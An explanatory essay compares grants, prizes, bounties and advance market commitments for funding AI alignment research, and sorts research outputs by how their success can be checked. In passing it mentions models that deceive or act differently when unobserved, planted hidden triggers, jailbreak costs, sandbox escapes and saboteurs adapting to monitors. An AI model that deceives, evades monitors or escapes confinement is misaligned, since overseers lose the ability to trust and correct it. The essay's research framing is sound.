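# Push and pull funding for alignment research when success is hard to verify

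## What push and pull funding are, and who pays for alignment research

Push funding, such as a grant or a salary, pays for research before anyone knows the result. Pull funding, such as a prize or a bounty, is money that a funder promises in advance and pays only if somebody delivers the result. Governments, charities and companies use both to get research that the market would not supply, and both have a long record in fields like vaccines and spaceflight. In 2026 several writers proposed much more pull funding for AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend and to tell whether they do. But a funder who pays for results has to recognise them, which is hard in much of alignment research.

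*Market Shaping*, Renaissance Philanthropy's guide for donors, includes a comparison from Edgar Zapata, formerly of NASA, between paying someone to mow the yard and paying someone to try to mow it. Push funding is like paying a gardener by the hour to try, so the householder bears the loss if the mower breaks down. Pull funding is like paying a fixed sum for a mown lawn, so the gardener bears that loss. Zapata was comparing two kinds of NASA contract, but the same distinction applies to grants and prizes.

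Some writers on AI safety use the two words the other way round. *Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses "pull" to mean waiting for researchers to apply for grants and "push" to mean recruiting them, so an ordinary grant programme would count as pull.

### The mechanisms

*Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) lists fifteen ways governments pay for innovation. Only some of them are very relevant to alignment research.

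A grant covers the costs of research, usually up front. A project grant funds work on a specific question with a defined method or goal, while a researcher grant funds a person with a broad agenda and lets them choose the questions. In both cases, a recipient who works honestly but finds nothing keeps the money.

An absolute prize goes to an entry that meets a target fixed in advance. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 km twice within two weeks. A relative prize goes to the best entry, whatever level it reaches. Clancy and colleagues give the example of the DARPA Grand Challenge, in which the US defence research agency offered $2 million for the fastest autonomous vehicle over a set desert course. That prize was also partly absolute, since a vehicle had to finish the course to win.

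A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each qualifying finding, usually a demonstrated flaw. Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security holes. A bounty differs from a prize in that many people can collect, and one person can collect repeatedly.

With milestone payments, a funder pays as a project reaches agreed intermediate results. NASA paid SpaceX this way while the company developed the Falcon 9 rocket. Renaissance Philanthropy estimates that NASA initially spent roughly $400 million on a capability that would have cost between $1.7 billion and $4 billion under a traditional contract that reimburses costs. Because the team receives some money along the way, it has to finance less of the work itself than a prize entrant does.

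An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to top up the price of a stated quantity of a future product if it meets a stated specification. The standard example is a $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines. An AMC pays out only as buyers take the product, so an invention that meets the specification but that nobody wants earns nothing. A hindsight prize rewards work years after it is completed, when its value is easier to see.

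Pull funding benefits a funder mostly by shifting risk and the choice of method to the performers. Clancy and colleagues point out that performers who bear the risk of failure have stronger incentives to succeed, and that the funder can specify the goal without specifying how to reach it. Pull funding also tends to select people who expect to succeed, a point Renaissance Philanthropy credits to the economist Michael Kremer. A grant applicant may expect to succeed or may simply want the grant, and the funder cannot easily tell which, but someone who spends their own money pursuing a prize probably believes they can win it. The drawbacks are that entrants need their own money to start and that the funder must be able to judge their results.

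### What alignment research produces, and why companies may buy too little of it

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, also funds alignment research through the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the project's subject into two challenges. The first is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and the second is to design systems that do not attempt them.

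People working on these challenges produce very different things. Some prove theorems. Others develop training methods, tests that expose bad behaviour, tools for reading what goes on inside a model (interpretability), or schemes for supervising an untrusted model (AI control). Some demonstrate a failure in an existing model, and some write arguments about how future systems might go wrong.

Three of the grants described in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* show the range of work the institute funds. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can inspect. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, including what a system should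 remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so that developers could better predict what training will produce. An outsider could measure whether the Stanford optimiser behaves as predicted, but it is much less clear what measurement would show that Bergemann and Morris had succeeded.

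The case for outside money rests on a general argument about knowledge, which Clancy and colleagues trace to the economist Kenneth Arrow. He showed in 1962 that private firms underinvest in research because knowledge is a public good. It is non-rival, meaning that one company's use of a training method leaves just as much of it for everyone else. It is also only partly excludable, because competitors can often copy what they see. The inventor therefore captures only a fraction of the value of the research and spends less on it as a result. That fraction is smaller still when an innovation benefits people who are not party to any sale, as a vaccine protects the unvaccinated neighbours of those who take it.

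Alignment research seems to fit this description well. If a badly aligned system did serious harm, much of the harm would fall on people who neither built it nor bought it, and a safety method that one company published would help its rivals too. But AI companies do pay for some of this work, because they have commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions. Underfunding is most likely for work that does little for the current product, such as theory that would be useful only much later or evidence that a whole approach is unsafe. Even a strong public-good case establishes only that somebody should pay, not whether they should use push or pull funding.

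### Specifying success, checking it, and checking it cheaply

People who say that success in alignment research is hard to verify may mean any of three problems. Each needs a different response from a funder.

One difficulty with pull funding is specifying success in advance. Clancy and colleagues note that "work to improve pandemic preparedness" may be precise enough for a grant, while a prize might need a target such as a universal vaccine at least 75% effective against two coronavirus genera. They give AI safety as an example of a field that lacks such a target. A policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks but be unable to say what a verifiably safe system would look like. Their framework for choosing a funding mechanism is built on three questions, one of which is whether the funder can specify a solution.

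A funder can easily define success as "the model never deliberately misleads its users", and most people would understand roughly what that meant, but checking afterwards whether a particular model meets the description is much harder. The model may pass every test its examiners devise and then behave differently in a situation they did not think of, or when it judges that nobody is testing it.

Checking results can also be expensive. Suppose a team reports that its training method removes some bad behaviour from large models. A second team could test this by repeating the work, but that might cost as much as the original research, and a contest with two hundred entries would need two hundred repetitions. The cost varies enormously between kinds of work. Oscar Delaney, whose essay *AI safety prizes* (2026) makes one of the fuller cases for pull funding in this field, observes that verifying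 a mathematical proof is far easier than producing one, whereas judging that a policy idea is good is harder than coming up with it.

A funder can face one of these problems without the other. For example, no company can list in advance the failures that nobody has imagined, but once a researcher demonstrates one, anyone with access to the model can often reproduce it in minutes. A funder who cannot specify a target can still run a relative prize or judge the work later. If checking is possible but very expensive, the funder might limit the number of entries or pay for better checking tools. If nobody can check the result, no prize design will help, and the funder has to pay people to try instead.

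### Who pays now

AI companies employ their own teams of alignment researchers, but it is hard to say how much they spend on them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's internal investment as heavy but gives no figure. It argues that companies are best placed to do work that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore theory and ideas that fit no company's plans. OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the UK's Alignment Project on that reasoning. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies also put money into an AI Safety Fund for outside research, which the Forum, the companies' industry body, now manages.

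Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 across technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million. The best overview of the other large funders is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest whose compiler warns that many of the numbers are guesses from public information.

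| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

The 2026 column totals about $1.75 billion for AI safety in a broad sense, including security, training programmes and, for some funders, policy work. A few sums may be counted twice because funders give through one another. The share that goes to alignment research is unknown.

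Governments spend less on alignment research directly. The Alignment Project pools money from the UK and other governments, companies and philanthropies. In its first round, it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, at £50,000 to £1 million each. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the UK government said in October it would put an additional £120 million into the institute as a whole, though much of the institute's work is testing models before release.

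Nearly all of this is push funding, including some that looks conditional. The largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made is $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation whose founding team came from UK AISI's Alignment Team and the research group Timaeus. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and on how much computing the work needs. These are conditions on inputs, so Resolution does not have to solve anything to receive the second part.

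### Why the question arose in 2026

By the spring of 2026, people in the field expected a great deal of new money. In April Manifund, a platform for funding small projects, held an essay contest on the subject, announced in Austin (2026), *Manifund essay prize on EA funding*. (EA is effective altruism, the movement for evidence-based giving from which many AI safety funders come.) One winner warned that more money was about to enter AI safety philanthropy than the field had ever seen, and asked whether anyone was ready to direct it, in an essay excerpted in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*. The following month Nan Ransohoff, who heads public goods at the payments company Stripe, brought the same worry to a much wider readership in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). Ransohoff valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake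 in OpenAI at about $220 billion, and also counted the pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth.

Delaney's essay followed on 31 July. It mainly argues that prizes suit cases where the goal is clear, but funders don't know how to reach it or who is best placed to work that out. Delaney also gives three reasons prizes might suit the new AI donors in particular. If a donor's investments are growing very fast, paying later is far cheaper than paying now. Judges in a few years may have advanced AI to help them. And researchers wary of taking money directly from AI company staff might accept it from a prize with clear criteria and independent judges.

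Delaney's support for prizes is qualified, however. Delaney thinks they are most promising for technology that verifies how data centres use their computing power, because a funder can write a detailed technical specification for it. Control is moderately promising, and parts of interpretability look suitable. Delaney doubts that anyone could specify a solution to alignment itself, or even a narrow part of one, in enough detail for a technical prize, and instead suggests more subjective arrangements such as annual awards for the best paper.

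Other advocates went further, arguing that a sudden rise in donations would overwhelm grantmaking because it depends on the labour of a few grantmakers, whereas anyone in the world could qualify for an open offer to pay for outcomes. They proposed a safety prize of $100 million or more, AMCs for auditing and interpretability tools, and rolling bounties for particular technical results. The most ambitious proposal would commit billions of dollars, on the theory that investors would then fund promising teams in exchange for a share of the winnings, as they do with start-ups. Its proponent accepted that these teams would pursue only what the rules specified, and wanted a few million dollars spent on choosing the targets first.

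When Delaney posted the essay to a forum under the name OscarD (2026), Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, replied that prize enthusiasts underestimate the work of finding entrants and overestimate the importance of a large prize pool. Chen still favoured experiments, especially with AMCs.

Anthropic's public offering in November then put a market price on much of the expected wealth. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates three streams of possible giving:

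- The company has placed 5% of its shares in a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November.
- Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more.
- The co-founders' pledge comes to $112 billion at the offer price, but the company's own filing describes it as voluntary and revocable, and the recipients are undecided.

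Nobody knows how much of this will reach alignment research. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities working on everything from global health to animal welfare are hoping for a portion. Even a small portion would matter, since one percent of the Public Benefit Fund is worth about $740 million at that November price. The money will also take time to arrive. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, the co-founders may have to wait until November for some of theirs, and the fund has announced no timetable for distributions.

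## Three questions that decide which funding mechanisms can work

Clancy and colleagues suggest that a donor choosing among fifteen funding mechanisms start with three questions the donor can probably answer. Can the donor name the problem, specify what would count as a solution, and tell in advance who is likely to find one? The answers rule out many mechanisms before the donor has to estimate any costs. Estimating the costs and benefits of every mechanism would be ideal, but Clancy and colleagues think it is impractical because someone funding an innovation rarely knows which technical paths are feasible or how capable the possible performers are.

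The same mechanism can work well in one case and badly in another that looks very similar. Clancy and colleagues give the example of a 2007 US law that required fuel suppliers to blend growing volumes of biofuel into their fuel. Corn ethanol met its targets through 2022 because producers already had a mature process. Ethanol made from the fibrous parts of plants fell far short, and regulators had to cut the required volumes repeatedly. Guaranteed demand was enough to get corn ethanol plants built, but it couldn't replace the scientific advances that ethanol from fibrous material still needed.

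The framework is written for governments, but it is also available as an online tool for a wider audience. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Atlas of Innovation*, the tool's intended users include new philanthropists whose wealth will multiply after Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

### The questions and what the answers allow

A funder can articulate a problem if it can say which work is in scope. "Advance the field of quantum computing" and "make AI go well" are too broad, since nobody could write a contract for either. "Find out whether a model has a hidden objective" is narrow enough. A funder with a very broad goal has to let performers choose the direction.

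Specifying a solution is more demanding, because the funder has to describe a result that an outsider could verify, but it lets the funder leave the method completely open. *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (Kalil 2006) illustrates the value of this with the Orteig Prize, which offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris. Charles Lindbergh won it flying alone in a single-engine plane, although the conventional wisdom was that the flight would take a heavy plane with several engines and a large crew. A funder choosing among designs would probably have rejected his.

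The last question is whether the funder can identify capable performers. This requires that capable people already exist and that signals such as track records, proposals and peer review help identify them. If so, the funder can choose a team directly, without paying competitors for the risk of losing or having several teams do the same work. If not, an open contest lets people select themselves. Challenge Works (2026), which runs such contests, argues that they bring in "unusual suspects". *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022) offers some independent support. It describes a study of 166 scientific challenges on an online platform, in which people whose own field was far from the problem were more likely to solve it.

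Clancy and colleagues combine the answers into six cases.

| What the funder can do | Best-suited mechanisms | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Neither name the problem nor identify performers | Field building, tax credits for research | The funder can only train more researchers or make all research cheaper |
| Identify performers, but not name the problem | Grants to researchers with open agendas, in-house science | Capable people choose the questions |
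| Name the problem, but neither specify a solution nor identify performers | Relative prizes | Competition reveals who is capable |
| Name the problem and identify performers, but not specify a solution | Research contracts, managed programmes, joint ventures | The funder pays for serious attempts, and researchers can change course |
| Name the problem and specify a solution, but not identify performers | Absolute prizes, milestone payments, AMCs, subsidies per unit | Anyone who reaches the target gets paid |
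| All three | Procurement contracts, project grants, loans | The funder can agree a result with a chosen team |

The listed mechanisms make the most use of what the funder knows, but others often remain possible. For example, a funder who can do all three things may still prefer a prize. Clancy and colleagues treat the list as a starting presumption and accept that the answers to the three questions are matters of degree. They leave it to future work to test whether funders who follow the framework get better results.

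Two of their classifications are hard to defend if taken literally. They don't list relative prizes as an option for a funder who can identify good performers but can't specify a solution, though such a funder could still hold a contest. They also count project grants as viable only if the funder can specify a solution, which would rule out a lot of existing alignment funding, including many of the 60-odd projects in the UK's Alignment Project. Elsewhere in the paper they say that a project grant only needs a precisely stated problem, which seems much more reasonable.

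### When nobody can specify a safe system

Absolute prizes, milestone payments and AMCs all require a target fixed in advance. If, as Clancy and colleagues believe, nobody can specify a verifiably safe AI system, these mechanisms are unsuitable for AI safety as a whole. The choice among the remaining mechanisms depends on whether the funder can identify good performers.

If it can't, the framework suggests a relative prize. If it can, the better options are a research contract or a managed programme like those at DARPA, whose directors fund several approaches and adjust the portfolio as results come in.

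Alignment funders are somewhere in between. They can judge established researchers by their records, but newcomers have none. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for instance, were senior professors at Yale and MIT when UK AISI funded them, so the institute could judge them even if it could not describe a successful result. The framework therefore seems to support contracts and managed programmes for known researchers, and relative prizes as a way to find others.

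However, somebody still has to decide which entry in a relative prize is best. Clancy and colleagues say little about this, because they treat describing success beforehand and recognising it afterwards as almost the same question. Judges can rank runners in a race with a clock, but they might be unable to tell which of two rival theories of why models deceive is right, and end up rewarding the one that is better written. A relative prize is useful only if the judges can rank the entries, even if nobody could have described the winner in advance.

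It makes more sense to ask the three questions about a particular piece of work than about alignment research in general, because a funder could test success on some parts of the problem. In Delaney's example, entrants would have to use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches the malicious actions of a stronger, deliberately misaligned model, with a minimum reliability and within a fixed computing budget.

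### The hold-up problem

Suppose a foundation offers $20 million for "a training method that makes models honest". A team spends three years on the problem and publishes a method, and the resulting models pass every test anyone can think of. The foundation then refuses to pay, because the models might still lie in a situation nobody has tested. A court would struggle to decide whether the foundation was wrong. The foundation keeps its $20 million, and everyone can use the method.

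Economists call this the hold-up problem. Most of the damage comes before any funder refuses to pay, because performers foresee that they may not get their reward and invest less or stay away. Clancy and colleagues therefore want more precise wording for a prize than for a grant, since a prize entrant relies on how the funder later interprets that wording.

In alignment research, a funder could refuse to pay because it sincerely doubts that the method works, and the team would lose just as much as if the funder were dishonest. Precise wording does not always prevent disputes. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea and set out the required accuracy in the Act. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but waited until 1773 for partial payment, after a bitter argument over the conditions (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011, *Inducement Prizes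 and Innovation*).

One remedy is to let people who save no money by refusing the prize decide whether to award it. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, payable only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with high certainty that someone has done it. Independent judges would address the worry about bad faith, but entrants would still have to guess what might convince the panel. Delaney does not favour a single big prize at the end, because progress will probably come in many small steps. Another remedy is a relative prize that must go to somebody, which removes the funder's reason to understate the quality of the entries, though the funder might then have to pay for poor work.

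A very precise target has the opposite risk. If the foundation replaced "honest" with a score on a fixed set of questions, a team could train a model to do well only on those questions. The foundation would then owe $20 million for something it didn't want. Delaney warns that entrants will exploit bad winning conditions in this way.

### Reasons to prefer one workable mechanism over another

Once a funder knows which mechanisms are possible, Clancy and colleagues suggest several further considerations, including how entrants will finance their work. Three others seem especially relevant to alignment research.

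Different teams' approaches may fail for the same reason. If all thirty teams in a contest assume that a model's deception leaves the same kind of trace in its internal workings, they could all be wrong. A prize sponsor can't do much about this because entrants choose their own methods, but the manager of a research programme can fund approaches that rest on different assumptions.

Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they learn. This matters if one team's partial result would help another, or if many teams would repeat the same failed experiment. Delaney suggests intermediate prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners publish them. That would reduce the problem, but the judges would have to assess half-finished work as well.

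Finally, early discoveries often spread to the whole field, and whoever turns them into a finished product may collect the entire prize. Milestone payments can reward the early steps separately. This works best if the funder can specify the steps in advance, which is often hardest in theoretical work.

### Three pieces of work

A funder can say fairly clearly that it wants a theory of why models deceive, but specifying what would count as a solution is difficult. If it offered a prize for a theory that predicts which of fifty unseen models will deceive their users, somebody could win with a statistical rule that explains nothing and stops working on the next generation of models, which are the ones the funder is worried about. If the funder knows good theorists, a research contract or an open-ended grant looks best. Otherwise, it could offer a relative prize, but it would need judges who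 can tell a good explanation from a persuasive one.

Nobody can list every hidden behaviour that a detection tool ought to find in a model, but organisers can train a secret behaviour into a model and pay whoever discovers it. Delaney cites a $50,000 contest by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which entrants had to work out the hidden trigger in a publicly available model. An absolute prize fits well here because the organisers knew the answer and anyone able to run the model could try. However, winning this kind of contest only shows that someone found a planted behaviour. A tool that can do that might still miss a behaviour that arose by accident in ordinary training.

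The third example, a tamper-evident device for data centres, is closer to hardware security than to alignment research. Such a device could show whether a data centre was only running AI models or was also training new ones. Delaney proposes either an AMC for a set number of devices that restrict data centres to running models, or a prize for a working prototype that meets cost and quality criteria. A funder can set a maximum price and slowdown, but tamper resistance is harder to specify because a device that has survived every attack so far may fail against the next one. The rules would need something like a test by a professional attack team with a stated budget and time limit.

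With those rules, an absolute prize, milestone payments or an AMC could all work. But even with a clear specification, the framework would favour an ordinary procurement contract if a government were the main buyer and already knew which firms could build the device. Security might be another reason to use a contract, as the government might not want to publish the design requirements or let unknown teams work on them.

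### The record of prizes with a clear finish line

The best quantitative evidence about prizes comes from farm machinery. Brunt and colleagues studied the annual competitions of the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939, in which 15,032 inventions competed and the society made 1,986 awards. The society announced most prizes a year ahead and tested the entries rigorously. Judges tried out reaping machines on working farms at harvest time, and tested ploughs with an instrument that the society's engineer had invented to measure the force needed to pull them. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough, then awarded it the next year to an improved version of one of those entries.

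Brunt and colleagues tested whether the prizes led to more invention by comparing patenting in different categories of machinery as the prizes on offer changed. They found no statistically significant effect over the full century, but they did find one for 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle. They consider the results for these years the most reliable because the society could not direct prizes towards fields that were already booming. An additional medal was associated with about 8% more patents in its category, and a gold medal with 12% to 16% more. Doubling the prize money was associated with an increase of less than 1%.

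Inventors did not seem to be just switching from other categories, but some may have delayed their inventions to fit the cycle, or patented inventions they would otherwise have left unpatented. The result rests on only 159 observations from one society, so it is decent evidence that a prize can induce invention but a poor guide to how large the effect would be today. Kudymowa and colleagues found no other study that established a causal effect of this kind of prize on innovation. They trust the direction of the result but doubt that we can learn much from it about modern prizes. Their wider review suggests that prestige is a stronger incentive than money, so alignment prizes may not need to be enormous.

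The society's accounts also show that good judging can be expensive. It offered an average of roughly £200 in prize money per show, at 1871 prices, while an 1878 estimate put the cost of the trials at £2,000 a year. That cost was a major reason the society later held fewer competitions.

Other historical evidence is less favourable. In *Prestige and Profit*, the economic historian Zorina Khan finds that inventors with commercially valuable ideas tended to bypass the Royal Society of Arts' prizes between 1750 and 1850. The society was left to reward weaker work, and it eventually called its own efforts "futile". Kudymowa and colleagues reply that inventors today can usually pursue both a patent and a prize. In alignment research, prizes might instead have to compete with well-paid jobs at AI companies.

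Modern prizes have had mixed results too. Scaled Composites, backed by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, won the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE in 2004. Brunt and colleagues report that the 26 competing teams spent over $100 million in total. Kalil contrasts this with the X-33, an experimental spacecraft for which NASA gave Lockheed Martin more than $900 million. NASA cancelled it after trouble with the fuel tanks and got no money back. The XPRIZE was clearly a good deal for its sponsor, but less clearly for society, because 25 teams spent money and won nothing, and some of their work must have been duplicated.

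In DARPA's first Grand Challenge, in 2004, no vehicle finished the desert course. A year later five did, and a Stanford team won the $2 million prize. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a study that compared participating researchers with similar ones who hadn't taken part. Over the following ten years, participants had 31% more distinct co-authors per year. This suggests the contest brought people together, but it doesn't measure progress on self-driving cars.

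The Google Lunar XPRIZE, announced in 2007, offered $20 million to the first private team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back images. The target was very clear, but SpaceNews reports that the organisers extended the deadline several times and let the prize expire in 2018 without a winner, which they blamed on fundraising, technical and regulatory difficulties. By then they had paid out over $5 million for milestones, according to CBS News' *Google Lunar XPRIZE Competition Ends After 10 Years, With No Winner*. The sponsor kept the rest of the prize money, as pull funding is designed to work, and the teams bore most of the loss.

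Such cases are weak evidence of how often prizes work, because people mostly remember the successful ones. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), a self-described incomplete list based on 10 to 12 hours of research, records no prize as having failed, although the Lunar XPRIZE had expired four years earlier. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, argues that even the famous historical cases, including the longitude prize, are potentially misleading. No one knows what would have happened without the prizes, either. Allen could have afforded Rutan's spacecraft anyway, and researchers were working on self-driving cars long before 2004.

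For alignment research, an even bigger limitation is that outsiders could check whether someone had met the goal of these contests. The organisers had to define what counted as a flight to space or a completed desert course, but they did not have to judge whether a theory was true or a machine was honest. Kalil wanted the US government to offer far more prizes, but still thought that prizes should not be the first choice for most science and technology, partly because nobody can define the results of fundamental research in advance.

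## Sorting alignment research by how its success can be checked

Six questions can help a funder find the best way to check a piece of alignment research. They are ordered roughly from the most reliable check to the least. The funder asks them in order about one output, such as a proof or a monitoring tool, and stops at the first one that fits.

1. Can a machine check it? Software can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones, and a program either passes its tests or doesn't.
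2. Can the funder score it on a held-out test, whose cases the entrants never see? If a training method is meant to make models less sycophantic, the funder can count how often a trained model gives in to a user's mistaken belief on new questions.
3. Can someone plant a known answer? Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel did this with their hidden trigger, and a funder could test detection tools in the same way.
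4. Can the funder pay people to break it? No fixed set of test cases includes everything a determined attacker would try, so for a security measure it makes more sense to hire attackers.
5. Do experts agree on its merit? A panel can award a prize sensibly if qualified people who read the entries separately come to similar conclusions.
6. Will only future systems tell? Some claims concern AI systems that don't exist yet, and no measurement today would settle them.

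Checks further down the list depend more on someone's opinion, so entrants are more likely to be denied a prize they deserved, and the funder has to offer more to attract them. The first check that fits may also not be enough on its own. For example, a funder might score a monitoring tool on a held-out test and then hire people to try to defeat it.

### Where common outputs fall

In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. A threat model is an account of how an AI system could cause serious harm.

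| Output | Best available check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formal guarantee about a training method | Machine | Proof-checking software can verify every step |
| Script that reproduces a newly found failure | Machine | Anyone with access to the model can run it and count the failures |
| Training method that reduces sycophancy | Held-out test | The trained model either gives in on unseen questions or doesn't |
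| Explanation of how a model does a task internally | Held-out test | A good explanation predicts what happens when researchers alter the model's internals on new inputs |
| Interpretability tool for finding hidden goals | Planted answer | The organisers know the goal because they trained it in |
| Evaluation meant to detect deception | Planted answer | It should tell models trained to deceive from ordinary ones |
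| Filter that blocks jailbreaks | Paid attackers | Attackers invent prompts that no test set contains |
| Sandbox that confines AI agents | Paid attackers | A single escape proves that it failed |
| Monitor that watches another model for sabotage | Paid attackers | A saboteur would adapt to the monitor |
| Research proposal | Expert agreement | It has no results to measure yet |
| Threat model | Expert agreement | Experts can find gaps in the story, though they may disagree about how likely it is |
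| Argument that training will produce models that scheme | Future systems | Today's models may differ from the ones the argument is about |
| Method for supervising AI far more capable than people | Future systems | Present tests have to use weaker stand-ins |

Some of these placements are debatable. An evaluation is an odd thing to buy because it is a test, so the funder needs something to test it against. Without models known to deceive, a funder whose deception evaluation finds no deception can't tell whether the result is accurate or the evaluation is useless.

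Security measures rarely pass or fail outright, so it is useful to grade them by the cost of an attack. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. A funder could require that a prize-winning system cost at least $50,000 to break, which would be much easier to judge than whether it is "secure".

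Threat models are near the bottom of the list because they often describe conditions that nobody can observe yet. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* similarly says that safety research in general matters most in future worlds that AI will already have radically transformed.

One project can also produce outputs that need different checks. If Bergemann and Morris prove a theorem about what an AI system should remember, a machine could in principle check the proof, but only people who know both economics and AI could judge whether the theorem describes any real system. A funder could offer a prize for proving a stated conjecture and a grant to search for conjectures worth proving.

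The wording of the target matters a lot for interpretability prizes. Delaney worries that the field will change direction and make a prize for a particular approach irrelevant within a year, and cites the decline of sparse autoencoders, a once-popular technique for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. A prize for finding a planted goal by any method would probably stay relevant longer than one for improving a particular technique.

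### Passing a check without reducing risk

All of these checks test whether an output does what its maker claims, not whether it makes AI systems safer, which is usually harder to determine.

Suppose a team proves that a model trained by its method will never take an action that its overseer would reject, provided the overseer understands every action. Proof-checking software confirms the proof. But the theorem guarantees nothing about systems whose actions the overseer does not understand, and people worry most about those systems, so the funder would have paid for a valid but nearly irrelevant proof.

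Benchmarks have the same weakness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Those were tests of ability, but a safety benchmark can mislead in the same way. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

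A planted answer can also hide a tool's weaknesses. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to read a model's internal activity and answer questions about it. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues, who built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation but detect the other, and 20 more models with secret words showed the same pattern. If a contest gave every entrant a clean model to build from, this flaw would never appear. But it could matter a great deal to a developer whose only suitable starting model is the one under suspicion.

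Better tests can narrow this gap but probably can't close it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers have to measure proxies such as honesty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this the most fundamental problem in giving AI systems safe motivations. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls it "generalization without room for mistakes", because a system has to reject catastrophic options that nobody could safely offer it in a test.

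A funder can at least decide whether a target matters before announcing a prize, with plenty of expert advice. The judges then only have to decide whether each entry hit the target. The first decision is still just as hard, but the funder can make it slowly and only once, instead of for every entry.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Pull funding makes most sense when checking research is much easier than doing it. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that checking usually is much easier, including in alignment. A shopper can tell which of two phones is better without being able to build either, and a reviewer can assess in hours a paper that took months to write. Leike was mainly interested in whether people could hand alignment research to AI systems and check the results, but a funder who pays strangers for results is in much the same position.

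John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has argued that the principle is false in general. In computer science, for example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Similarly, someone buying a phone can compare screens but will not notice a security hole, and so cannot reward the manufacturer that avoided it. If nobody has thought to look for the biggest problems in alignment, a judge may be no better at noticing them in someone else's work than in their own.

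Leike's argument seems right about outputs such as a proof or a working exploit, and Wentworth's about claims that something is free of flaws. If a reviewer says a paper overlooks an important case, its author can usually confirm it in an afternoon. If the reviewer says nothing is missing, the author learns much less, since the reviewer may have overlooked the same case the author did. Funders can therefore pay for demonstrated flaws with more confidence than for safety.

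In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, evaluators judge results mostly by a score. In normal science, researchers run experiments and argue about what the results mean. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, evaluators can't rely mainly on experiments or formal methods and have to fall back on "just thinking about it". Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress in this third kind.

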